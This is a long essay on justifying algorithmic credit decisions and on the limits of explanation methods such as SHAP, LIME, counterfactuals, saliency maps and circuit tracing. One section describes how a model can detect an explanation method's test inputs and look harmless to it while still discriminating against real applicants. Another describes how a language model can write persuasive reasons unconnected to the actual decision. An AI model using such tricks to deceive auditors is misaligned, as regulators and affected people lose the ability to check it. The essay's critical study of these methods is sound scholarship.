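The justification for the refusal fails at the link between the seasonal worker's moves and the risk that she won't repay. The formula subtracts half a point for each change of address because moving more often correlated with repaying less often among past borrowers with the same income and the same number of missed payments. Many of those borrowers may have moved because of money trouble, such as losing a job or falling behind with the rent, but the seasonal worker moves to earn her 36,000 euros. The model's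 four numbers contain no reason to count moving against someone who moves for work.

Zerilli discusses a medical case with the same structure. A system trained on hospital records found that pneumonia patients with asthma recovered better than others. The likely cause was that doctors treated asthmatics more aggressively, and anyone who knew this could see that asthma was no reason to treat a patient less urgently. Sometimes nobody can find such a cause, and Zerilli thinks that even a detailed account of the system may then not be enough for a reviewer to judge the decision, although it would be rash to dismiss a correlation just because it is surprising. The bank is in a better position because it could ask past borrowers why they moved.

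With no moves, her probability would have been 45.0 per cent, still below the threshold. She would have passed only if she had had neither the moves nor the missed payment, which would have given her 69.0 per cent. If the bank dropped changes of address from the model and fitted the formula again, the other weights would change too. The 45.0 per cent therefore does not show what a better formula would have given her, so the bank could not use it to claim that it would have refused her anyway.

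Some evidence suggests that organisations tend to leave out the link between the rule and the case. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed in a European Union database after restricting users' content. In 18 of them, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule that the platform cited. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. Still, the pattern is familiar from ordinary refusal letters, which state a rule and an outcome without explaining how the rule applies.

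To justify trusting the link, the bank would need evidence that it holds for people like her. It has almost none, because hardly anyone like her appears in its records. In Toulmin's terms, the qualifier is too strong for the backing.

The formula does include one consideration in her favor, her income, which adds 1.8 points. Her reply, "I moved for work," removes the reason for counting the moves at all, rather than adding another point in her favor. A weighted sum of these three facts cannot make that correction, but a deep network could learn the exception if occupation were among its inputs and the records included enough seasonal workers.

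Researchers who model legal reasoning have a simple way to represent such exceptions. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes precedents written as three rules: one favours the plaintiff, one favours the defendant, and one settles which prevails when they conflict. The bank's rules might be that frequent moves count against an applicant, that moves made for work do not, and that the exception prevails. A bank with such rules could show her that it had considered her side.

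Toulmin's layout has no separate place for authority, because anyone may argue a claim like his example, that Harry is a British subject. Brandes treats authority as part of the backing. This fits a loan decision badly, since evidence that a formula predicts well does not give anyone the right to decide by it. A private bank can point to its freedom to choose its borrowers within the law, but a welfare office would find it harder to defend its right to use the same formula. Huang and Grote cite the view that public decisions should rest on common principles and not on propositions that citizens might reasonably reject, and "people who move often are a bad risk" could well be such a proposition. Authority also matters inside the bank, because an employee who writes the letter but cannot overrule the score is defending a decision they did not make.

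### Whether a good record is enough

The bank might prefer to send a much shorter letter, saying that its model is right 99 times in 100. Some philosophers think that this claim, if properly backed up, is the best epistemic justification an opaque model can have. Their position is a form of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process.

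Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They argue against the alternative of making an opaque program transparent by building a second, simpler program that shows how the first one works. A doctor would then need a reason to believe that the second program represents the first correctly, and because the second may be just as opaque, the same question arises again. They conclude that trust has to come from evidence outside the algorithm. The argument doesn't apply to the bank's formula, which anyone can read directly, but it would if the bank used a deep network.

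The evidence they have in mind is more than a list of past successes. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sorts it into three kinds: the algorithm's technical performance, its fit with scientific knowledge and expertise, and its survival of debate, testing and replication by others. His main example, a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, shows why all three are needed.

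Wu and Zhang used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how often a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the pictures. Durán nevertheless denies that they had any justification for believing, on the basis of facial traits, that someone is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's categories have no connection with any accepted knowledge about those laws and conditions.

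The bank's weight on changes of address is also likely to fail this test, however well it predicts. Durán's reliabilism requires some account of why the link between address changes and the predicted outcome deserves trust, though it doesn't require reasons for each decision.

Huang and Grote also argue that justification applies to the whole model, which makes it global in Kolářová and Schmude's sense. Ordinary applicants cannot assess reliability themselves, so experts produce the evidence and the public receives assurance that it exists and meets proper standards, much as laypeople rely on science. Developers and operators carry the burden of proof, whereas a person who contests a single decision has to find the error herself. Huang and Grote cite Dishaw (2025) for the opposing view that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision.

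A model that is right 99 times in 100 but wrong about you is a good test of both views. The 99 covers all of the model's decisions, and its refusals can be wrong much more often. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and 200 of them would default. The model refuses 200 people, of whom 150 would default and 50 would repay, and it lends to the other 50 defaulters. It has made 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, so it is right 99 times in 100. Yet a quarter of its refusals are wrong, so a refused applicant learns very little from the overall figure.

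A reliabilist can answer that the relevant record is the model's record on refusals, or on refusals of people like you. But you belong to many groups, and the model may have a different error rate in each. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and he suggests that this is why IBM's Watson for Oncology had trouble abroad. Despite its success in the United States, only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis.

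Suppose that of every 100 people the model refuses, 99 would default, and that this holds in every group anyone has thought to check. If you are the one who would have repaid, then on the whole-model view the bank had a justified false belief about you, and there is nothing more to say about your case. Many people find this unsatisfying, and an example famous among lawyers shows why. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Any one spectator is slightly more likely than not to have climbed the fence. Hardly anyone thinks a court should make him pay on that evidence, and raising the share of gatecrashers to 99 per cent does not obviously help, because the evidence still contains nothing about him in particular.

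The analogy is not exact, because the loan model does use facts about you. Reasons for your particular refusal would add a great deal if you have some feature that the model missed. If the bank cites your six changes of address, you can produce your work contracts, whereas you have no way to answer a statement that such refusals are right 99 times in 100. But you may resemble the other 99 in every respect that anyone could discover and still be the one who would have paid. The bank can then give you reasons that are true, relevant and well supported, and it will still have refused a good borrower.

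Reasons for the single case are therefore useful mainly for exposing exceptions, while a track record supports the link. In Toulmin's layout these are different parts of one argument, and a bank with only one of them has an incomplete defence. Durán and Jongsma would accept at least half of this, since they say that justified belief in a reliable algorithm's results is "necessary but not sufficient" for a physician to be justified in acting, and that people must still deliberate about what to do.

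The dispute matters in practice when a bank has to choose between accuracy and reasons. Suppose the only model that can give reasons is right 97 times in 100, while another is right 99 times in 100. In 10,000 decisions, the first makes 300 mistakes and the second makes 100. Unless objections from applicants correct at least 200 of the first model's mistakes, more people suffer from errors under that model. Anyone who insists on reasons has to explain why those additional people should suffer, and the answer depends on what people are owed when a decision is made about them.

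### How a conclusion was reached and how it is defended

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a scientist arrives at a result, which he called the context of discovery, from whether the evidence supports it, which he called the context of justification. If a chemist gets an idea from a dream, other chemists will rightly ignore the dream and look at the experiments.

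Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses this distinction to explain how scientists get good results from opaque networks. In one of his cases, from knot theory, researchers suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They then identified the three geometric quantities that most influenced the predictions and used them to formulate a conjecture. They later proved a corrected version of it. The proof does not rely on the network, so the network's opacity does not matter.

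Duede's position is more qualified than the reliabilists', though other writers sometimes cite him on their side. He thinks that opacity is harmless when the network only suggests where to look, but that it blocks the evaluation required for justification when people treat the output as the finding itself or base a high-stakes decision on it. Past accuracy supports confidence in the output, but in his view it typically falls short of the standard of most scientific disciplines.

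A bank could follow the mathematicians' example. The model would flag the seasonal worker's file, and a member of staff would then ask for her contracts and bank statements and base the decision on those. The letter could then leave out the model. In the case described, though, the bank's only ground for the refusal is the model's score.

Lawyers have long applied the distinction to judges. The legal realists, a school of the early twentieth century, stressed that intuition and personal bias influence verdicts, while the published judgment gives reasons based on law. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) cites the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt and uses this point to argue against explainable AI. Nobody asks which neurons fired while a judge reached her decision, and in Górski's view, technical explanations of a credit model give the applicant similar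 information.

Górski proposes "justifiable AI". The bank should give the applicant a convincing account of the facts of her case and the legal and contractual provisions that apply, connected by an argument that she and a supervisory authority can follow. Drawing on European data protection guidelines, he says the account should cover four things: which categories of data the bank used and why they are pertinent, how it built any profile of her, why the profile is relevant, and how the profile was used in the decision. The model's inner workings can remain opaque. Górski compares the bank to a court that has heard an expert witness. The court may follow the expert, but its judgment must say more than that an expert has decided. Likewise, a bank should not be able to justify its decision by citing only a score.

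This demand is right for most parts of the letter. Requiring the bank to say why changes of address are pertinent would especially help the seasonal worker, because the bank would have to find a reason or admit that it has none.

The trouble is that somebody could write the whole defence without looking at the model. Górski suggests that a language model could draft it from the case file and the output of technical explanation methods, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. A good drafter would produce a persuasive defence whatever the credit model had done.

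To see why this matters, suppose that the bank secretly replaces its formula with one that ignores changes of address:

$$z = -1 + 0.02 \times \text{income} - 1.0 \times \text{missed payments}$$

The seasonal worker now gets a $z$ of −1.28 and a repayment probability of 21.8 per cent, so the bank still refuses her. It sends the same letter, which explains that frequent movers have defaulted more. This is still true of past borrowers, but it now has nothing to do with the refusal. If she proves that she moved for work, she will refute the letter's explanation, but the decision will not change because the formula does not count her moves.

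A defender of the letter might reply that a decision is right if good reasons support it, wherever it came from. People do accept this about judges. But a judge who has given a reason in public is expected to stand by it in the next case, and a higher court can hold her to it. The formula does not change when the bank writes a letter. Whatever the letter offers as the link, and as grounds for trusting it, has to concern the link that the bank actually used. The standard and the authority are different, since the bank can defend those without opening the model at all. (Reasons that had no part in the decision are a large subject of their own, under the name of rationalisation.)

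Reading the letter more carefully would not expose the substitution. Brandes notes that any check based only on the record of a decision has the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. To tell them apart, someone has to compare the record with something outside it.

Zerilli suggests a test that does not require a complete account of the model. He argues that to know a decision was justified, we need to know that the factors cited for it were operative. If they were, they should let us predict, much better than chance, what the system will do with other inputs. The letter implies that an applicant with the same record but no moves would score higher. Her probability does rise under the original formula, from 3.9 to 45.0 per cent, but it stays at 21.8 per cent under the replacement, so there the letter fails the test.

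Zerilli acknowledges that the test has a weakness, since a stated reason may predict well because it is correlated with the real one. He gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. An explanation that cited race might predict the model's scores even though the model never used race, because race is correlated with both factors in most data. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it draws attention to the correlation. But it would not justify an individual decision, because it gives the wrong reason.

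### Who can supply which part

Proposals for what operators should provide differ mostly in which parts of the argument they cover. In *Transparency as design publicity* (2021), Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò propose that operators publish a system's goal, a measure of how well it achieves that goal, and the evidence for the measurement. This supplies the standard and much of the backing. The seasonal worker would learn from it that the bank wants to predict repayment and how well it does so, but not that she lost three points for her moves. In *"Just" Algorithms* (2021), Gianclaudio Malgieri proposes a statement in which the operator shows that its system is lawful, fair and accurate, which comes closer to the moral justification for using the system at all.

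*Record Sufficiency* reports Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer's argument that explainability is not enough to make algorithmic decisions legitimate, and that they must also be justifiable and contestable. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes the pair's 2021 formal framework, in which people contest decisions by appeal to norms and justifications. In the loan case, the applicant could invoke a norm that lenders should not penalise people for taking work where they find it. The bank would then have to reply with an argument about lending, not a more detailed printout of the formula.

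Zerilli concentrates on the single decision, and thinks an explanation in the form of beliefs and goals is often enough to judge it. His example is a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "I believe that snow indicates a wolf, and this picture has snow in it" is short, and anyone who knows about wolves can see that the reason is bad. The bank's equivalent would be "frequent moves indicate default, and she has moved six times", which gives her the facts and the link. Zerilli is explicit that the reader needs to bring the relevant standards, such as those of prudent lending, so they have to come from somewhere other than the explanation.

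The proposals fit together better than their authors' disagreements might suggest. The table shows what would have to come from where.

| Part of the justification | What the model can contribute | What has to come from people or institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | The purpose of lending, the definition of default, the 50 per cent threshold |
| Facts | The inputs it received | A check that they are true and complete |
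| Link | Its weights, or the results of tests if it is unreadable | A reason why moving should count |
| Grounds for trusting the link | Its outputs on test cases | What those borrowers really did, and whether they resemble her |
| Considerations on the other side | The weight it gives to her income | Her account of the moves, and someone able to act on it |
| Authority | Nothing | The law, the bank's policy, the powers of its staff |

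A language model would not change the right-hand column much. It could write about the purpose of lending, but what it wrote would not commit the bank to anything until someone with the authority to commit the bank adopted it.

The row for the other side is the hardest to fill in afterwards, because it depends on who was involved before the refusal went out. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) recommends against uses of AI that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. It argues that in other roles, even an opaque system can support decisions that people are able to explain. At the bank, a member of staff might read the score together with three years of work contracts and have the power to approve the loan. If staff may only sign the model's output, nobody has considered why the applicant moved, and whoever writes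 to her will have to think of an answer after the decision.

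## What a faithful description of the model can report

Nobody can read a deep network the way they can read the bank's formula, so someone has to test the finished model and summarize the results. Researchers have developed many methods for doing this, but they are for answering different questions, and the answers are easy to confuse.

### Shapley values

The best-known form of feature attribution uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based a method called SHAP on it. In SHAP, the team members are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the case at hand and its output for a baseline, such as a typical applicant.

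To calculate the shares, start from the baseline applicant and switch the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values, noting how much the output moves at each step. The effect of an input can depend on which inputs came before it, so average over every possible order. If $F$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ have the real applicant's values, the share of input $i$ is

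$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

Take as the baseline an applicant with an income of 40, no missed payments and one change of address. Her log-odds are 0.5, a repayment probability of 62.2 per cent, so the bank would lend to her. The seasonal worker is at −3.2. The formula simply adds its terms, so the order makes no difference, and each share is the weight times the distance from the baseline:

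| Input | Seasonal worker | Baseline | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 36 | 40 | −0.2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Changes of address | 6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Total | | | −3.7 |

The order does matter for probabilities. If the missed payment comes first, it lowers the probability from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent. If it comes last, after the moves have caused most of the drop, it lowers the probability only from 10.0 to 3.9 per cent. Averaged over all six orders, the missed payment accounts for 15.4 percentage points of the total drop, the moves for 39.9 and income for 3.0.

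Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the shares add up to the whole difference, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share doesn't shrink if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. This is a strong argument for the formula, but it leaves the choice of baseline open. In the table of contributions in the first section, the seasonal worker's income added 1.8 points. Here it subtracts 0.2, because she earns less than the baseline applicant. Against a baseline income of 30, it would add 0.3. All three numbers are true, and a bank could make her income appear to count for or against her by choosing the baseline.

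Most models cannot run with an input left out, so SHAP fills the gap with an average over the data. The usual shortcuts treat the inputs as independent, so the software may evaluate combinations that rarely occur. Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical. Three inputs require 8 outputs and thirty require more than a billion, so the software works from a sample.

An input with a small share can still change the decision. Income has the smallest share in the table, yet a higher income is the only single change that would get her the loan.

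### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such statements partly so that people could contest decisions without having to understand the model. They find them by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

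Here $x$ is the applicant's record, $x'$ is an altered record, $f$ is the model, $y'$ is the output she wants, and $d$ measures the distance between the two records. The first term penalises records whose output differs from $y'$, and the second penalises records unlike hers. In practice, the computer searches for the best $x'$ at one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and searches again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

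Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of input $k$, a measure of how much that input usually varies in the data. Dividing by it makes inputs in different units, such as euros and changes of address, comparable. Adding absolute differences rather than squared differences favours answers that change only a few inputs.

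The bank refuses only applicants under 50 per cent, so the seasonal worker needs log-odds of at least zero. An income of 100 would give her exactly zero, and she would pass. It is also true that she would pass on her present income with no missed payment and one change of address, which gives 57.4 per cent, and that she would pass with an income of 80 and no missed payment.

Which of the first two counterfactuals is nearer depends on how much each feature varies among other people. Suppose that missed payments and changes of address each have a median absolute deviation of 1, and that income has one of 16. The higher income is then at a distance of 4 and the cleaner record at a distance of 6. If incomes vary half as much, the higher income is at a distance of 8 and the cleaner record is nearer, though neither she nor the formula has changed. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people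 several different counterfactuals, partly because the nearest may involve something the person can't alter. She can't undo her moves, and few people can nearly triple their income.

They tried the method on a small network, with 941 weights, that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. The first version of the search produced impossible values. Race, which the data coded as 0 or 1, came out at 0.3 or −0.4, and when they forced it to be 0 or 1, some students needed a grade average of 8.4 or −1.6. A better distance measure brought the grades back into a normal range.

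The counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, so the predictions for them depended on it. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race was irrelevant for these students, since a counterfactual reveals only some of the things a decision depends on.

They also point out that searching for counterfactuals is nearly the same as searching for adversarial examples. "This picture would have been labelled 'gibbon' if every pixel value had shifted by 0.007 in the following pattern" is a true counterfactual about the panda photograph and is faithful to the network, but it doesn't help a person understand the decision. For images, the search therefore also needs some way to restrict itself to realistic pictures.

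### Surrogates and saliency maps

Another approach is to approximate the model near the case in question with a simpler one. The best-known method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input, runs them through the model, and fits a short weighted sum to the outputs, with copies closer to the original counting more in the fit. The reader then looks at the weights of this local surrogate instead of the model's own.

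In a surrogate fitted very close to the seasonal worker's record, each fewer change of address would add about 1.9 percentage points to her probability of repayment, so five fewer would add about 9 points. The model's actual gain is 29 points, from 3.9 to 33.2 per cent, because the logistic curve gets steeper. The surrogate is accurate for small changes but badly wrong for the large ones she would need.

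Saliency maps do the same for pictures, colouring each pixel or region by its importance to the output. The simplest uses the gradient, the rate at which a category's score changes as each pixel changes. Gradient maps look noisy, so researchers have devised many variants. Some multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies. GradCAM works from a late layer of the network to mark broader regions. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the score back to the pixels, which produces very crisp pictures.

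### Tracing a computation inside a language model

All of these methods relate inputs to outputs and skip the steps in between. Researchers had already traced some of those steps in language models when a new method for doing so appeared in 2025. Single units are hard to interpret, so researchers train an auxiliary network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of the model using a much larger number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

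Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They built a "replacement model" in which transcoders replace parts of an 18-layer language model. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features contributed to later features and to the output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues, describes a model that answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because changing the intermediate step changed the output.

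The method's coverage is limited, as Anthropic has acknowledged. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released the method for models with public weights, describes the graphs as revealing a model's steps "(partially)". Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the first paper, reports that the largest replacement model matched the original's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) on only 50 per cent of prompts.

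For a single prompt, researchers can correct the mismatch by adding back whatever the transcoders got wrong. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which the documentation of the software package *circuit-tracer* lists alongside features and input tokens. Error nodes have no readable meaning, so a graph that runs mostly through them explains little.

The original method also froze attention, which lets a language model draw on earlier words. A graph could show what information passed from one word to another, but not why the model drew on the earlier word. Later in 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic extended the graphs to cover part of this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. These graphs come from the model's activations, so researchers can compare them with the reasons the model gives when asked to explain its answer.

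### Testing whether a description is faithful

Freiesleben and König (2023) point out in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that all of these methods are hard to test because there is usually no correct explanation to compare their results with. An engineer can check a bird classifier's answers against the right species, but a saliency map is used precisely because no true account of the network is available. Researchers therefore mostly look for signs that a description is unfaithful.

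In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a simple test of this kind. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the resulting saliency maps with the originals. Randomising the weights destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change completely. Gradient and GradCAM maps did change. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same, even with every weight randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

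A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked plausible parts of the pictures. The signs of the Integrated Gradients values changed in both tests, but the outline of the object remained visible, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map of a useless network for that of a good one.

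Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way, and such a map can still mislead. The test has nevertheless become routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed to be interpretable and found that the classifier's maps changed greatly when its weights were randomised.

A stricter test removes the pixels that a saliency map marks as important and retrains the network. If the map is right, accuracy should fall more than it does after removing random pixels. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, summarises a study by Hooker and colleagues which found that the pixels chosen by the conventional saliency methods mattered no more than random ones.

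Another warning sign is that explanation methods contradict one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements in their work. They also compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the inputs in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. For a seven-input network trained on criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations on multiple defendants. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the eleven most important words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 on large regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

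It is tempting to conclude that most of these methods must be wrong. The loan formula shows why that doesn't follow. Three common calculations give these results for the seasonal worker, all in log-odds:

| Calculation | Income | Missed payments | Changes of address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (effect of one more unit) | +0.05 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Gradient times input | +1.8 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Shapley share against the baseline | −0.2 | −1.0 | −2.5 |

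The missed payment matters most according to the gradient. The moves matter most in the other two calculations, but income ranks second with a plus sign in one and last with a minus sign in the other. Every entry in the table is correct, and the model's four numbers are all visible. The gradient measures the effect of one more missed payment or one more move, while the Shapley shares divide up the gap between her and someone else.

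Krishna and colleagues' results fit this. On the tabular data, gradient maps agreed strongly with SmoothGrad maps, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The disagreements were between these two pairs. Freiesleben and König make the general point that each method describes one aspect of a model and neglects others. In practice, though, users rarely know which aspect they are looking at. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of the responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to choose.

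A later paper, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), proposes training models partly for agreement between explanation methods, so that developers can decide how much disagreement to tolerate. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness because two methods can agree while both leave out what matters.

### A biased model that looks harmless

The owner of a model may also want its description to be misleading. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how to achieve this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial inputs, which are often easy to recognise. For example, LIME adds random noise to every input, so some of its test applicants might have 1.3 missed payments. A dishonest bank can train a detector for such cases, then use a harmless model on anything that looks like a test and a discriminatory one on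 real applicants.

Slack and colleagues built a model that decided whether defendants were high-risk purely by whether they were African-American, then built versions of it to fool the explanation methods LIME and SHAP. LIME ranked an irrelevant input first, instead of race, for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84 per cent of them. When the original model judged credit applicants by gender alone, the attack succeeded in 91 per cent of cases against LIME and 85 per cent against SHAP. The versions built to fool LIME still made the same decisions as the original discriminatory models for all real cases. Those built to fool SHAP made the same decisions for 91 per cent of defendants and 80 per cent of credit applicants.

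Researchers are still developing defences against this attack, including *SHLIME* (2025). Freiesleben and König think people have drawn the wrong lesson from such results. They argue that LIME correctly described the model's behaviour on artificial applicants, which is what it measured, and that an owner who can fool one method cannot always fool every method. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a regulator who receives the LIME output has still been deceived. A simple count of the model's decisions would have caught the bank, since the model had to discriminate among real applicants to be of any use to it. Wachter and colleagues similarly expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions do.

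### What attributions cannot guarantee

Even when a model's owner is honest, some attributions are mathematically limited in what they can reveal. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved such a limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

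Suppose that someone wants to know which of two ways a model behaves near a case, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the case with simple bent lines elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Now take any rule for guessing the behaviour from the attribution. Let its specificity be its worst chance of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity the same for the second. Then

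$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

Suppose a model's only input is income, and its log-odds are 0.5 at the baseline income of 40 and 0.3 at an income of 36. Completeness then requires income's attribution at 36 to be −0.2, whatever the model does between those two incomes. In one such model, the log-odds might rise steadily from 36 to 40. In another, they might fall from 0.35 at an income of 35 to 0.25 at 37, then climb to 0.5 at 40. An applicant at 36 who earned slightly more would raise her score under the first model and lower it under the second, but her attribution is the same under both.

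The theorem does not apply to the loan formula, because someone who knows that a model is linear can work out its behaviour from the attribution. It concerns the worst case within a large family of models, so it does not show that attributions usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at ordinary cases. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether one could tell from the attributions how the output changed when one input moved by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but none of the methods did on images. The researchers advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. For the seasonal worker, that would mean submitting her application again with the income changed.

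In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a theorem about models trained on strongly correlated inputs, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce equally accurate models that rely on different inputs from the pair. A ranking of inputs by importance that is faithful to each model will then change from one run to the next. They report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, and propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more models and reporting ties where inputs are interchangeable.

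These results need independent confirmation. The work is a preprint, and it misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. But the basic phenomenon is not in doubt. Elton cites brain-scan classifiers of equal accuracy whose saliency maps differed between training runs. The main reason for an applicant's refusal may therefore depend on a random number. Averaging across the 25 models would hide that from her, because only one of them made the decision.

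### Models that are their own description

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that explaining opaque models is the wrong approach when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation of an opaque model can never be completely faithful. If it were, it would compute the same thing as the model, and nobody would need the model. She recommends instead using models that people can read, such as short lists of rules or scores with few terms.

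Her argument sets a high standard. A road map leaves out most of the landscape without being false, and a partial description of a network can likewise be true of the part it covers. But it is usually hard to know how much the description covers, and a readable model removes that doubt. A readable model can also give people good reason to distrust it, as when someone reads the loan formula and sees at once that it penalises moving.

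On tables of data, readable models often lose little accuracy, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and number of past offences, and predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) used the pneumonia records in which patients with asthma seemed to be at lower risk. Its model adds up one curve for each input and a few for pairs of inputs, all of which a doctor can look at as graphs. The model scored 0.86 on the ranking measure that Wu and Zhang used for their face classifier, compared with 0.85 for an opaque ensemble of decision trees. Doctors could also see the asthma term and remove it.

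Rudin argues that when many different models fit a table about equally well, there is a good chance that some of them are simple. Having many such models makes attributions unstable, but it also helps anyone looking for a readable model, though not every table is guaranteed to have one. The most accurate methods for tables are mostly opaque. Large ensembles of trees have held that position for years, joined more recently, on smaller tables, by pretrained networks such as TabPFN (Hollmann et al., 2025).

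Images are much harder, because a single pixel means nothing on its own and even a short rule about pixels would be unreadable. Elton doubts that Rudin's programme will succeed in general. He notes that the leading image classifiers are not interpretable in her sense, and that even heavily compressed ones need at least 100,000 adjustable numbers to do well on ImageNet. He agrees with her that nobody has rigorously established a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but he sees a good deal of evidence for one.

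Rudin's group has tried a compromise. *This Looks Like That* (Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that classifies bird photographs by comparing parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adding up the similarities. The network was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. The final sum is easy to read, but the layers that compute the similarities are as opaque as those in an ordinary network. A user can see that the network matched two wings, but not which features made them similar.

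### Dependence and whether it is acceptable

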